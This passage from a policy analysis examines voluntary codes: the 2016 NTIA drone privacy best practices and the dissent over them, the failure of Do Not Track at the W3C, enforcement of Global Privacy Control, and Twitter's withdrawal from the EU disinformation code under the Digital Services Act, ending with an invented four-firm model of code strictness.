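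A first combined draft appeared in December. A smaller group then negotiated a new draft, which NTIA circulated on 22 April 2016. Ten organisations put their names to the version for the last meeting: Amazon, the drone company PrecisionHawk, the former Google research lab X, four trade associations, CDT, and two think tanks, the Future of Privacy Forum and New America's Open Technology Institute. Amazon apparently led for industry, according to an ACLU analyst's account, *Industry-Dominated Group Writes Drone Privacy “Best Practices” That Don’t Deserve the Name* (Stanley, 2016).

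On 18 May the participants agreed to end the process, and the April draft became the final text with few changes. NTIA's final *Voluntary Best Practices for UAS Privacy, Transparency, and Accountability* (2016) differs from the April draft of the same title in two ways that matter. ("UAS" stands for unmanned aircraft systems, the official term for drones.) The final version has a broader and firmer exemption for news organisations, and a tighter clause on using drone data in decisions about jobs, credit and health care.

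### Twenty-one supporters

NTIA listed 21 organisations as supporting the text.

| Type | Supporters |
|---|---|
| Companies | Amazon, Intel, PrecisionHawk, X |
| Drone industry associations | Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), Commercial Drone Alliance, Small UAV Coalition |
| Technology and business associations | Consumer Technology Association, CTIA, NetChoice, Software & Information Industry Association, U.S. Chamber of Commerce |
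| News and media groups | News Media Coalition, Newspaper Association of America, National Association of Broadcasters, Radio Television Digital News Association, Digital Content Next |
| Privacy and internet policy groups | CDT, Future of Privacy Forum, Open Technology Institute, Online Trust Alliance |

These groups endorsed the document but did not sign it, since it had no procedure for signing. The list of endorsers also makes the support look broader than it was, because the news groups on it were supporting rules for other people. The text does not apply to news organisations, which may use drones as they would any comparable technology in public spaces, under their own ethics rules and existing law. News Media Alliance's *NTIA "Best Practices" on UAS Privacy* explains that the news groups endorsed the document because of this protection.

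AUVSI urged operators to adopt the practices, but only where a flight raises privacy concerns that are "novel or unique" to drones. It argued that nobody should hold a drone to a higher standard just because it has no pilot on board. An operator who thinks a drone photograph is no different from one taken with a ground camera could therefore follow AUVSI's advice and still ignore the practices.

### The makers and hobbyists who declined

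AUVSI's principle led the biggest makers of consumer drones to refuse to sign. DJI, GoPro, 3D Robotics and Parrot had left the Small UAV Coalition around the beginning of April 2016 and formed the Drone Manufacturers Alliance (Dillow (2016), in *Drone Makers Create New Lobbying Group After Split From Google, Amazon*). The coalition they left later co-wrote the text. The alliance brought its own edits to the last meeting, so it was apparently willing to bargain over wording, but its members did not sign. Their spokeswoman, Kara Calvert, pointed out that no such guidelines exist for security cameras or for people carrying cameras on ladders and rooftops, and argued that drone users should not face tougher rules (Koenig (2016), in *Privacy fears*).

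In *Drone Privacy Regulations*, a commentary in a drone trade publication, McNabb (2016) thought the makers had a good point, since helicopters and long lenses have existed for decades. Access Now answered in *These aren’t the drone standards you’re looking for* that people will collect information more often as it becomes cheaper and easier to do so. A drone can also follow someone home, which a man on a ladder cannot do. But the makers were right that much of the text, such as the clauses on retention and marketing, would make equal sense for a camera on a pole.

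The alliance and DJI also joined nine other companies and groups in a joint statement that NTIA published. The nine included Yuneec, another drone maker, and the Academy of Model Aeronautics, which represents hobbyists. None of the eleven appears among the supporters. Most of the people the text addressed were hobbyists. In May 2016 about 450,000 of them had registered at least one drone, while some 5,600 drones were registered for commercial use. The drafters wrote an appendix for hobbyists, "Guidelines for Neighborly Drone Use", but no hobbyist organisation endorsed it. The makers' endorsement would also have been useful because they could have put the advice in the box with every new drone.

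The makers refused to sign because they opposed special rules for drones, while the privacy groups refused because they thought the rules too weak, so no change made to satisfy the ACLU would have persuaded the makers to sign.

### What "a compelling need" allows

The ACLU, EFF and Access Now answered the April draft with fifteen joint requests, and the ACLU added one more on the free-speech rights of non-commercial operators. In the ACLU's *Letter from Privacy Groups to Participants in the NTIA Multi-Stakeholder Process*, the groups thanked the drafters and acknowledged agreement on "several important points". They said companies wanted to advertise compliance with practices that privacy advocates had endorsed, and should have to make some basic commitments in return.

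They objected mainly to clause 2(b), on continuous surveillance. Under the adopted wording, operators should avoid flying "for the specific purpose of persistent and continuous collection" of data about individuals, unless those people consent or there is "a compelling need to do otherwise". In the letter, they asked for a promise never to do this except in "specific special situations where express consent has been granted".

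Suppose an insurer suspects a customer of faking a back injury and has a drone follow him every day for a week. The insurer could call the suspected fraud a "compelling need", since the drafters did not define the phrase and only the insurer would decide whether the fraud qualified. But under the letter's wording, the flights would break the rule.

Some exception is easy to defend. If a security company's drone follows a known thief across a rail yard, the thief won't give express consent, and under the letter's version the company should stop. Search and rescue is a more obvious case, but the text already excludes emergency response and journalism. That leaves few good uses for a general exception, and the drafters could have listed them. Stanley could not think of an unobjectionable case. He asked whether Amazon was planning such surveillance with its delivery drones and, if not, why it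 wouldn't agree to a plainer statement.

CDT's Chris Calabrese cited the same clause as a success. He told Koenig that CDT had got all the important protections it wanted, including one against persistent surveillance even in public places. Clause 2(b) does improve on existing law, which gives people little protection in public. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, explained in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020) that courts generally do not treat a person in public as being in seclusion, so a claim for invasion of privacy is hard to win. But a company with a reason to watch someone can easily get around the clause.

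### The other disputed clauses

| Clause | Adopted wording | What the letter asked for | A flight on which they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Informed, but "express or implied, depending on the context" | "Meaningful, freely given, express permission" in most cases | A festival puts up a sign about filming by drone and treats everyone who walks past it as having agreed |
| Private places | Avoid deliberately collecting identifying data where the operator knows the person reasonably expects privacy, without consent or a compelling need | Never there, or in any private space, without express written consent | An investigator photographs a named person behind a garden fence |
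| Sharing | Make a reasonable effort not to share data for purposes missing from the privacy policy, or for marketing without consent | No sharing for any purpose without consent | A surveying firm whose policy mentions "research partners" sells them footage of named workers |
| Retention | Make a reasonable effort not to knowingly keep data longer than reasonably necessary | Delete unneeded data, including anything collected by accident | An estate agent's drone, filming a house for sale, also catches a neighbour the agent knows by name |
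| Which data count | Data that identifies someone, but not if it "likely will not be linked" to a name | Data that is likely to be linkable to a name | A firm keeps clear footage of strangers' faces with no plan, for now, to identify them |

The definition in the last row affects all the others because the clauses on consent, sharing and retention cover only footage that meets it. The letter objected that the adopted test could depend on the operator's intentions at the time of filming, which can change. Facial recognition makes it easy for an operator to decide later to identify people in the footage.

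In the garden case, the adopted wording relies on the legal phrase "reasonable expectation of privacy". The Supreme Court has held, in cases about police searches, that people have no such expectation in a fenced yard that planes or helicopters can see into, and GAO notes that courts often borrow from those cases in private disputes. The letter therefore asked the drafters to list backyards, homes, churches and doctors' offices as examples of private places. They did not, so an investigator could argue that the clause does not cover gardens.

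The letter somewhat overstated the problem when it said the draft let operators share data for any purpose, including marketing, since the draft did discourage marketing without consent. Access Now argued more convincingly that a promise to make a "reasonable effort" to follow one's own privacy policy is weaker than existing law, because the FTC already acts against companies that break their policies.

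Stanley wrote that the proposed changes "were rejected", which is nearly true. Only one of the three groups' fifteen joint requests changed the text in substance. That request concerned the groups' objection, also in their letter, that an operator might use data gathered without consent to decide who gets a job, a loan or medical treatment. The April clause restricted such uses only for data collected "without consent and not pursuant to a contract". The final version drops the contract exception and requires consent or specific legal permission for the uses themselves, though the consent may still be implied. This is close to what the groups had requested.

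### What split support did

NTIA recorded that "a diverse group of stakeholders" had reached consensus. The next day, its blog post *Finding Common Ground on UAS* (2016) listed privacy and consumer advocates among those who agreed. CDT's support justified the word "diverse", even though the ACLU refused. NTIA did not use the word for the supporters of the facial recognition text a month later.

Later government descriptions left out the dissent. The law firm Wiley's *NTIA Concludes UAS Multistakeholder Process; Releases Consensus Document on Voluntary Best Practices* mentioned that some participants had declined, but the Department of Transportation called the text the result of outreach to "privacy advocates and industry". The White House's *Enabling a New Generation of Aviation Technology* (2016) named CDT and the Future of Privacy Forum as supporters and omitted the groups that had refused.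 It also announced that Amazon and Google "have committed" to the practices, although NTIA had listed Amazon and X only as supporters. The same fact sheet encouraged operators to decide "whether and how" to apply the practices.

The split probably weakened the three dissenting groups' bargaining position. They were offering their endorsement in exchange for stricter wording, but the companies already had endorsements from CDT and the Open Technology Institute, so they could call the text a joint achievement without making further concessions. If all the privacy groups had refused, the companies would have had to choose between accepting stricter wording and publishing an industry-only document.

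The facial recognition talks suggest how that might have gone. The drone text is weak, but it has a limit on data retention, a process for deletion requests and consent rules for marketing and hiring. The trade associations put none of these in their facial recognition text. CDT's presence in the drafting group is probably one reason for the difference. Amazon and X also bargained for themselves instead of leaving everything to their associations, and some businesses hoped that an agreement would prevent tougher regulation, Koenig reported.

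Future of Privacy Forum's *Multi-Stakeholder Group Finalizes Agreement on Best Practices for Drone Use* (2016) called the agreement a boost for self-regulation and defended qualifiers like "reasonable" on the ground that full compliance would be impractical for some hobbyists and small firms. That is a fair defence of requiring only a "reasonable effort" to give notice, since a teenager with a drone cannot warn the whole neighbourhood. It doesn't explain the exception for a compelling need, which a small operator would seldom have.

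Stanley thought that every company flying drones should comply with the document, as the "very bare minimum", but that NTIA should reject it and keep the talks going. Access Now allowed that it might improve privacy but would only call it "kind of okay practices". CDT compared it with drones flying "without any rules", as Calabrese put it. The two sides judged the document against different standards, but they agreed that operators should follow it. Those who refused to sign objected to companies advertising the practices as the best available, with the names of civil liberties groups attached.

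The demand that NTIA reject the text conflicted with the rules of the talks, which said the agency should not substitute its judgement for that of the participants. More talks might have helped a little, since one clause improved in the last four weeks. But the businesses already had 21 names in support of the text and faced no threat of legislation, so they had little reason to reopen the rest.

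### After May 2016

Much of the follow-up went into telling drone users about the practices. NBAA (2016), the business aviation association, fully endorsed them and encouraged its members to build them into their operations. In June the government announced that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) would give all users recommended privacy guidelines at drone registration and through its mobile app, and would teach commercial pilots about privacy. In the White House's *New Commitments to Accelerate the Safe Integration of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), industry associations pledged to educate drone users about privacy, a weaker commitment than promising that their members would follow the practices.

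Nobody knows how many operators followed the practices, because the text sets up no register, reporting requirement or monitor. An operator can adopt them without telling anyone. Wiley thought that breaking a public commitment to the practices could lead to an FTC case, but the text's qualifiers would make it hard for the FTC to prove a breach of most clauses.

Rash (2016), in *'Voluntary' NTIA Drone Best Practices Likely to Shape Federal Law*, predicted that the FAA would soon issue binding privacy rules much like the voluntary practices. The FAA issued its rule for small commercial drones the following month but included no privacy requirements, because it considered privacy outside its remit.

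Congress did slightly more in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018. Section 357 made it US policy that people should fly drones in a way that respects privacy (OMB.report's *Authorizing Statute*). Section 375, as printed in the U.S. Code, makes it an unfair and deceptive practice for a commercial drone operator to violate a privacy policy. Neither section mentions the NTIA text. The law firm ZwillGen pointed out that the practices had already called for operators to have privacy policies, but this similarity doesn't prove that Congress borrowed from them. The Act is closer to the dissenters' position on companies that break their policies, because it has no "reasonable effort" qualifier.

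The Act also gives operators a reason to ignore the practices. It does not require a privacy policy, according to the FTC, and only records Congress's opinion that commercial operators should have one. A company that follows the NTIA text and publishes a policy can face FTC action for breaking it, a risk that a company without a policy does not run. ZwillGen nevertheless read Section 375 as a reason for every commercial operator to keep a current policy.

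Supporters also used the text to argue against legislation. AUVSI recommended that states and cities let commercial operators adopt the practices instead of passing a patchwork of new laws (CIO's *US agency releases privacy 'best practices' for drone use*). The drafters had made this argument easier by writing that they did not intend the practices as a template for future legal obligations, partly because mandatory rules could raise free-speech problems.

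In 2022 an FAA advisory committee on flights beyond the pilot's line of sight reported "general consensus" that privacy legislation deserved further consideration. The News Media Coalition denied there was a consensus in *Privacy and the UAS BVLOS Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2022), and cited the 2016 practices, including the sentence about not being a template. By its count, only three of the dozens of participants had argued for new drone privacy laws: the ACLU, EFF and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). The 2016 dissenters were still asking for what the voluntary practices had not given them, and the coalition, which had supported those practices in 2016, was citing them to argue against the dissenters.

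ACLU and EPIC (2025) told the FAA that neither it nor Congress had yet put adequate protections against aerial surveillance in place. In July 2026 the ACLU, EFF and EPIC filed joint comments on the FAA's proposed drone restrictions with a fourth group, which appears as "CTD" in the title on the ACLU (2026) page. This is probably a slip for CDT. If so, the privacy groups that split over drones in 2016 are now working together on the issue.

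## Companies leave: Do Not Track and the EU disinformation code

NTIA could publish its drone practices without the big drone makers because any operator could follow them, but Do Not Track depended on the companies that left. It was a browser setting that asked advertising companies to stop tracking users around the web, and it worked only if those companies chose to comply. Their main alliance quit the talks on a standard in September 2013, and the group writing it closed in 2019 without finishing. The EU's code on disinformation also lost a company whose conduct it aimed to change when Twitter withdrew in May 2023, but the code survived and has had a formal place in EU law since July 2025.

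### A request that companies could ignore

A web page usually comes from many computers. A news site supplies the article, advertising and analytics companies supply elements embedded in the page, and the reader's browser sends a separate request to each. A company whose elements appear on thousands of sites can build a record of what one person reads on all of them.

Under *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019), a browser with the setting switched on adds the line "DNT: 1" to its requests, meaning that the user prefers not to be tracked. "DNT: 0" means that the user allows tracking, and no line means that the user has expressed no preference. The signal "alone does nothing to enhance a user's privacy" (Fielding and Singer, 2019), since it blocks nothing and a company that receives it can carry on as before.

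Browser makers had little trouble adding the Do Not Track signal. Microsoft did so in March 2011, Apple in April 2011 and Google in November 2012, according to the technology news site LWN. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops the web's technical standards, formed its Tracking Protection Working Group in September 2011 to settle the harder question of what a company should do when it received the signal. Browser makers, advertisers, privacy groups and academics took part.

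The group's eventual answer is in *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019). Suppose someone reads about diabetes on a news site and then looks at shoes in an online shop, and the same advertising company has elements on both pages. If the browser sends the signal, the advertising company must not connect the two visits. It may still collect what it reasonably needs to bill advertisers, limit how often a person sees an advertisement, fix errors and detect fraud. The news site may keep a record of what the person read there and use it to recommend articles, but must not pass it to the advertising company. A company that disregards the signal must tell the browser and give its reasons in its privacy policy.

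None of this bound a company that had not adopted the text, and adopting it carried a legal risk. A server could reply to the browser with a code meaning that it did not track. If that reply was false, the FTC could treat it as a deceptive public promise, so sending no reply was safer.

### What counts as tracking, and who sets the default

Two years into the talks, the members had still not agreed on a definition of "tracking". The final documents define it as collecting data about a person's activity "across multiple distinct contexts" and keeping, using or sharing that data outside the context it came from. A context is everything that one party controls, or that several parties control jointly. A company with many popular services could combine what someone did on all of them, while an advertising firm that appeared only on other people's sites could not combine what someone did across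 those sites. The definition matches what most people would object to, but it would have cost some companies far more than others.

The advertisers had a narrower idea of what the signal should stop. The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a coalition of advertising trade groups, made its own proposal in 2013. According to the law firm Perkins Coie (2013), it would have limited companies' ability to keep the addresses of the specific pages a user visited, but let them keep collecting and using general information about the user's presumed interests, such as "interested in travel". Someone who had compared hotels in Lisbon with the signal switched on would still have seen travel advertisements on unrelated sites. The proposal offered some protection, because a list of addresses reveals much more than a label. But a user who had asked not to be tracked would probably not have expected to keep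 receiving advertisements based on tracking.

The dispute over default settings did more damage. According to TechSpot, the industry had agreed to honour the signal as long as browsers did not switch it on by default. On 31 May 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would have it on by default. In *To Track or Not to Track* (Microsoft, 2012) the company cited a Pew survey in which 68 per cent of respondents were not OK with targeted advertising. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a founding member of the DAA, responded on the day of the announcement in *“Do Not Track” Set to “On” By Default in Internet Explorer 10* (2012). The Bureau called the decision a step backwards in consumer choice and feared it would harm the publishers who supply free content.

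Roy Fielding, a co-author of the Do Not Track standard, then wrote a patch that made Apache, the most widely used web server software, ignore the signal when it came from Internet Explorer 10. He argued that the signal protects nobody unless recipients believe that "a real human being" set it (International Association of Privacy Professionals, 2012). Critics replied that Windows told users about the setting during installation, so anyone who accepted the "express settings" had made a choice.

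Both sides had a point. If two thirds of people dislike targeted advertising, a browser that assumes they object will be right more often than one that assumes they don't. But a signal that every copy of a browser sends gives the recipient no information about the person using it, and the companies had volunteered to respect individual choices, presumably expecting few people to object. Honouring the signal cost companies little while hardly anyone used it, but much more once a major browser sent it for everyone. Perkins Coie attributed the DAA's 2013 proposal to rising use of the signal.

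The final text matched Fielding's position. A general-purpose browser must leave the preference unset until the user chooses, although installing a product with a name like "SuperDoNotTrack" can count as a choice.

### The departures of 2013

Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford graduate student who had helped write the original proposal for the signal, resigned from the working group at the end of July 2013. His letter appears in full in AdExchanger's *Jonathan Mayer To ‘Do Not Track’ Working Group*. He counted 10 in-person meetings, 78 conference calls and 7,148 emails, and noted that the deadline had slipped from January 2012 to July 2013. At least 23 issues remained formally open, including what information websites could collect and whether they could ignore browsers that broke the rules. He said that the DAA's proposal would do little to protect privacy, and that the group lacked a definitive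 base text and clear rules for making decisions.

Two weeks earlier the group's co-chairs had rejected the DAA's proposal because they found it at odds with the group's aims and with the weight of opinion among its members. They kept a text known as the June Draft as the basis for further work. W3C, which had convened the group and had the power to overrule the advertisers, defended the decision in *Establishing the Meaning of Do Not Track* on the ground that "consensus does not mean unanimity".

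The DAA left on 17 September. Its managing director, Lou Mastria (2013), complained in a letter to the W3C's chief executive that the group had not agreed on what harm it was trying to prevent, what tracking meant, how to limit the use of unique identifiers, or what effect a user's choice should have. He objected that the W3C was designed "to build consensus around complex technology issues, not complex public policy matters". He also accused Peter Swire, a law professor the W3C had brought in as co-chair to calm the dispute, of abandoning its normal procedure to reject the DAA's proposal.

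Mastria supported his case against the process by quoting Mayer, though he left out Mayer's opinion of the DAA's proposal. The two men wanted opposite results but both described a group without reliable rules, which makes the criticism more credible than if only one side had made it. In Schmidt's terms, the lack of reliable rules is a failure of throughput legitimacy. That failure does not fully explain why the advertisers left. The DAA had been unhappy with the process since at least October 2012 but walked out only after it lost the vote on substance.

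Hirschman thought departures should worry those left behind when the people leaving have somewhere else to go, as Mayer and the DAA both did. Mayer turned to the Cookie Clearinghouse, a project of Mozilla and Stanford's Center for Internet and Society to list which sites browsers should allow to set cookies and which they should block. Browsers can block cookies without advertisers' cooperation. The DAA had its own scheme, in which an icon on advertisements leads to information and an opt-out. Mastria said the icon appeared more than a trillion times a month, and he promised to convene a rival forum on browser signals.

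In October the W3C polled the remaining members on what to do next. Pfeifle, writing for the IAPP, reported 16 votes for the group leaders' plan and 26 against. Seventeen people preferred to stop work altogether, three more would accept stopping, and 22 opposed it. The most popular option, with 21 votes to 15, was to finish the technical description of the signal first and deal with compliance afterwards. Some 66 members had not voted.

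Several of those who wanted to end the talks were privacy advocates. John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog said the group should disband, and Lee Tien of EFF had lost confidence that it would produce a standard EFF could support. Microsoft and the W3C's chief executive wanted to continue. Some of the advertising associations on the DAA's board also stayed on, according to Next TV's *DAA Exits W3C Do Not Track Working Group*. The DAA itself had left the talks, and by June 2014 it was asking the W3C to drop the work (Associations Now (2014)).

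### A text that nobody used

The group did better at drafting after the walkouts than before. It settled the definition of tracking and the question of defaults, and brought both documents to Candidate Recommendation, the stage at which the W3C looks for evidence that people are using a text. The compliance document reached that stage in April 2016. This fits Hirschman's "good riddance" idea, as did the facial recognition drafting after the consumer groups left.

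It also left the advertisers a way to adopt the signal. The document on the signal contains no rules about what a company must do when it receives one. A server can identify whichever set of rules it follows, so the DAA's members could have implemented the signal and cited their own principles.

Very few companies adopted Do Not Track on any terms. Twitter, one of the exceptions, began honouring the signal in 2012 and stopped in 2017, explaining that the industry-wide approach it had hoped to encourage had not appeared. An advertising company that honoured the signal alone would have lost data that its competitors kept collecting. The DAA was the body best placed to get them all to honour it, but it had walked out. The Interactive Advertising Bureau put the DAA's reach at more than 90 per cent of the online advertising business.

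The group closed on 17 January 2019 and republished its work as Notes, a type of W3C document that carries no endorsement from the membership. The members had discussed how to explain the closure. In an email exchange posted by Seltzer, a draft statement blamed W3C members who would not implement the standard, and a reply blamed websites instead. The published explanation, which named no one, was that deployment had been insufficient and that neither browsers nor third parties nor "the ecosystem at large" had shown signs of planning to support the standard.

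Since 2014, California had required websites to disclose how they responded to Do Not Track signals. The law did not require them to honor the signals, so a site could comply by stating that it ignored them.

### The signal returns with a law behind it

In 2018 California gave residents the right to stop businesses selling their personal information. Exercising it one website at a time was tedious, so developers, publishers and advocates designed a second browser signal. In *Global Privacy Control (GPC)*, Zimmeck, Snyder and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the signal relies on concepts that the Do Not Track group developed. Justin Brookman, one of the editors, had co-chaired that group. The signal is a line reading "Sec-GPC: 1" and, like Do Not Track, it blocks nothing.

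| | Do Not Track | Global Privacy Control |
|---|---|---|
| What the user asks | Not to be tracked across sites that different parties control | Not to have personal data sold, shared or used for cross-site advertising |
| Who decides what a company must do | The working group, for companies that adopt its text | State legislatures and regulators |
| What happens to a company that ignores it | Nothing, unless it had promised to comply | Possible fines in states that give the signal legal effect |
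| Status at the W3C | Notes published in 2019, after the work ended | Still a Working Draft in April 2025 |

As a W3C standard, Global Privacy Control had not got as far by 2025 as Do Not Track had in 2016. It has much more force, however, because state regulators and laws outside the W3C back it. Zucker-Scharff, Brookman and Zimmeck's *Global Privacy Control (GPC) Legal and Implementation Considerations Guide* traces how this happened. In January 2021 California's Attorney General advised businesses that the signal was a legally binding opt-out. A month later fewer than ten websites had adopted it. In August 2022, after a sweep by the California Department of Justice, the makeup company Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million over allegations that included failing to respond to the signal. Colorado began a register of binding signals in February 2024 with Global Privacy Control as its only entry,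 and at least ten other states have passed laws that provide for such signals.

The dispute over defaults came back, and this time regulators decided it. Colorado does not allow pre-installed general-purpose browsers to send the signal by default, but a product marketed as protecting privacy may send it without asking the user again. The Do Not Track text drew almost the same line with its "SuperDoNotTrack" example, though in Colorado an advertiser who dislikes the line can't ignore the signal.

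*California's Opt Me Out Act* (CalPrivacy, 2026) requires every web browser to include an opt-out signal by 1 January 2027. Do Not Track did not lack browser support, but California's law also covers the businesses that receive the signal. On 4 December 2026 the state's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy (2026), opened formal rulemaking that would recognise Global Privacy Control by name and require businesses to honour a signal before they deploy tracking technologies used to sell or share data. Under the draft, *Proposed Text of Regulations* (CalPrivacy, 2026), a business would have to follow the browser's signal even if the customer's account settings allow sharing, though it could point out the conflict and ask for consent.

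Many companies still disregard the law. Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, ran an automated check of 11,708 sites for records of a visitor's opt-out status. Among the sites that showed evidence of selling or sharing data and kept such records, 44 per cent marked the visitor as opted out in every record in December 2023, 43 per cent in February 2024 and 45 per cent that April. About two thirds of the sites that appeared to sell data kept no such records, so the check provides little information about their compliance.

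A 2026 audit by webXray, reported by The Record, alleged that Google ignored opt-out requests 86 per cent of the time. In February 2026 Disney agreed to pay $2.75 million to settle a case that included its failure to treat opt-out signals as valid, then the largest settlement under California's privacy law (WilmerHale). Fines of this size are small for a company like Disney, which may be one reason compliance is patchy. Even so, the legal duty achieved more than the eight years of talks did.

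### Twitter leaves the disinformation code

The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation began in 2018 as a set of self-regulatory standards for online platforms and the advertising industry. The code, convened by the European Commission, was strengthened in 2022 with the aim of turning it into a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. It has 43 commitments and 128 measures, including steps to keep advertising money away from people who spread disinformation, access to data for researchers and cooperation with fact-checkers. Signatories include fact-checking organisations and civil society bodies as well as platforms, and some commitments, such as those on advertising systems, don't apply to fact-checkers. Each signatory chooses the commitments relevant to its services.

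Twitter had signed the 2022 version of the code before Elon Musk bought the company that October. Its first report under that version, in February 2023, contained little data and nothing on its work with fact-checkers. On 26 May 2023 Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible for the DSA, announced that Twitter had left. "You can run but you can't hide," he wrote, adding that fighting disinformation would become a legal obligation that August.

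Twitter's withdrawal ended only its own commitments. The remaining signatories did not have to reopen the text, and Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok went on reporting under it. But the code no longer covered a platform that mattered more to political news than its size would suggest.

The first comparison of platforms under the code appeared four months later. TrustLab, a company that measures harmful content, had run a pilot in Spain, Poland and Slovakia covering roughly 6,000 posts on Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, Twitter and YouTube. It searched each platform for keywords connected with known false stories and measured what share of the results contained misinformation or disinformation. Twitter had the highest share, at more than 40 per cent, compared with around 30 per cent on Facebook and under 10 per cent on YouTube. Věra Jourová, the Commission vice-president in charge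 of the code, pointed out that the worst performer was the platform that had left the code.

The comparison is weaker evidence for the code than it appears. The percentages come from searches designed to find false stories, so they don't mean that 40 per cent of what people saw on Twitter was false. TrustLab measured the platforms once and had no figure from before Twitter withdrew, so it cannot separate the effect of leaving the code from that of the staff cuts and policy changes after Musk's takeover. Facebook and YouTube had both signed the code, yet the gap between them was larger than the gap between Facebook and Twitter.

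Other platforms remained signatories but dropped some of their commitments. In January 2025, as the signatories prepared the code for its new legal status, Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checking into search results or YouTube and would drop its fact-checking commitments. Democracy Reporting International, an NGO in Berlin, found that the largest platforms signed up to nearly a third fewer commitments in 2025 than in 2022, with fact-checking among the areas cut most.

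The text of the code hardly changed. According to the website of the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, as it is now called, it is the 2022 version with technical amendments and small changes to the preamble. The biggest change is in the lists of commitments that each company accepts, since some companies dropped commitments while remaining signatories. These partial withdrawals attracted less attention than Twitter's departure, but they probably mattered more for fact-checking, because Google's search engine and YouTube reach many more Europeans than X does.

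### How the Digital Services Act treats a refusal

Article 45 of the DSA requires the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators, to encourage voluntary codes. When a significant systemic risk concerns several very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU), the Commission may invite them, as well as smaller platforms and civil society groups, to help draw up commitments and a way of reporting on them. Hermanns (2025), in *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*, explains that disinformation falls under this article because the Act lists harm to civic discourse and elections as systemic risks.

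The Commission and the Board endorsed the disinformation code on 13 February 2025, and on 1 July 2025 it changed from a code of practice to a code of conduct, which gave it legal effects. For a very large platform, full adherence may now count as an appropriate way of reducing the risks that the Act requires it to reduce, and the platform's annual independent audit must cover its commitments under the code (European Commission). The first reports under the new status, covering July to December 2025, came out in 2026 (Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* (2026)).

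Joining the code is voluntary, but under recital 104 in the preamble to the Digital Services Act, a platform's "refusal without proper explanations" of the Commission's invitation to take part may count, where relevant, in deciding whether it has broken the Act. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but create no duties, so the Commission could not fine a platform merely for staying out.

But if the Commission accused a platform of doing too little about false stories during an election, it could treat an unexplained refusal to join the code as a sign that the platform had not taken the risk seriously. A platform that had explained why it relied on notes written by users instead of fact-checkers would have a better defence, provided that the notes worked. Under the recital, joining a code does not by itself prove compliance either. A platform that stays out has to show compliance in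 some other way, as AI companies outside the AI Act's code do.

The recital does not fit Twitter's withdrawal well. When Twitter left, the code was not yet a code of conduct under the Act, and the Act's main duties did not apply to the company for another three months. The recital would apply more clearly if X, as the company is now called, refused a new invitation without giving reasons.

The Commission's actions against X under the DSA have been on other grounds. It opened proceedings in December 2023 and in December 2025 fined X €120 million for three breaches. X's blue checkmark, which anyone could buy, misled users about which accounts the company had verified. Its public archive of advertisements was not transparent enough, and X had not given researchers the access to public data that the Act requires. The part of the case about illegal content and the manipulation of information stayed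 open. In January 2026 the Commission opened a new investigation into X's AI chatbot, Grok, after people used it to make sexualised images of others, and extended the existing case to X's systems for recommending posts.

Two of the three breaches concerned advertising transparency and access for researchers, which the code also covers. None was about leaving the code or the amount of disinformation on X. A platform that gives up its promises on those two subjects still has legal duties on them. The Act may also lead a company to rejoin a code. A very large platform that breaches its special duties, which include those two, must submit a plan to put things right. Under Article 75, that plan must include a commitment to take part in a relevant code of conduct "where appropriate".

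### Why one text died and the other survived

Neither text required unanimity, so that doesn't explain what happened. The W3C's chairs rejected the advertisers' proposal over their objections, and the group finished its Do Not Track documents without them. But the W3C needed evidence of use before it would approve the standard, so the advertisers could block it by not using it, even though they had no veto over the wording. The disinformation code had no such requirement, and each signatory's commitments take effect for that signatory whatever the others do.

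How much a code depends on the departing party explains much more. The DAA represented most of the companies that would receive the signal, so after it left, browsers were sending requests that the industry had collectively declined to honor. Twitter was one of several platforms, and Google could still remove advertising from disinformation sites without it. Losing Google or Meta altogether would have tested the code more severely. The fact-checking chapter gives an idea of the result, since it remains in the text but no longer covers the largest search engine and video platform.

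The legal backstop is harder to weigh because it worked differently in the two cases. The two browser signals, Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control, come close to a natural experiment. Many of the same people designed both for similar purposes, and companies began to honour Global Privacy Control in large numbers only after California made them. It isn't a perfect comparison, because Global Privacy Control is less demanding than Do Not Track was and public attitudes to data collection had hardened in the meantime. But companies could escape Do Not Track's rules entirely by walking out of the talks, whereas they have to obey Global Privacy Control in California even if they dislike it.

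The DSA gave the remaining platforms a reason to stay in the disinformation code, since adherence could help them show that they complied with the law's mandatory duties. The law did not bring back X (formerly Twitter). The code had already lasted from 2018 to 2023 before the law's main duties applied to anyone, and it would probably have survived Twitter's withdrawal without the law. Fewer of the other platforms might have stayed, though, once US politics turned against fact-checking.

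The same law also made signing more demanding. Before July 2025, a platform that fell short of its commitments risked criticism from the Commission. Since then, an auditor has had to check every year whether each platform meets its commitments. Google gave up its fact-checking commitments less than six months before the audit requirement began.

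## How the prospect of refusal changes a code while it is being written

A company can influence a voluntary code while the wording is still open by telling the drafters what it will not sign. If they want its signature badly enough, they may weaken the terms for everyone. The convenor then has to choose between wide coverage and strict requirements. Twitter, by contrast, left the EU's disinformation code after the signatories had settled its text, so its departure changed only who followed it.

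### Four firms and one code

In this invented example, four firms share a market, and each will sign any code up to a certain strictness on a scale from 0 to 10. Firm A has 40 per cent of the market and accepts strictness up to 3. Firm B has 25 per cent and accepts up to 6, firm C has 20 per cent and accepts up to 8, and firm D has 15 per cent and accepts up to 10. A rough measure of what the code achieves is its strictness multiplied by the percentage of the market held by the firms that sign.

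| Strictness of the code | Who signs | Market covered | Total with no law | Total if a law holds every firm to at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D | 100% | 300 | 400 |
| 6 | B, C, D | 60% | 360 | 520 |
| 8 | C, D | 35% | 280 | 540 |
| 10 | D | 15% | 150 | 490 |

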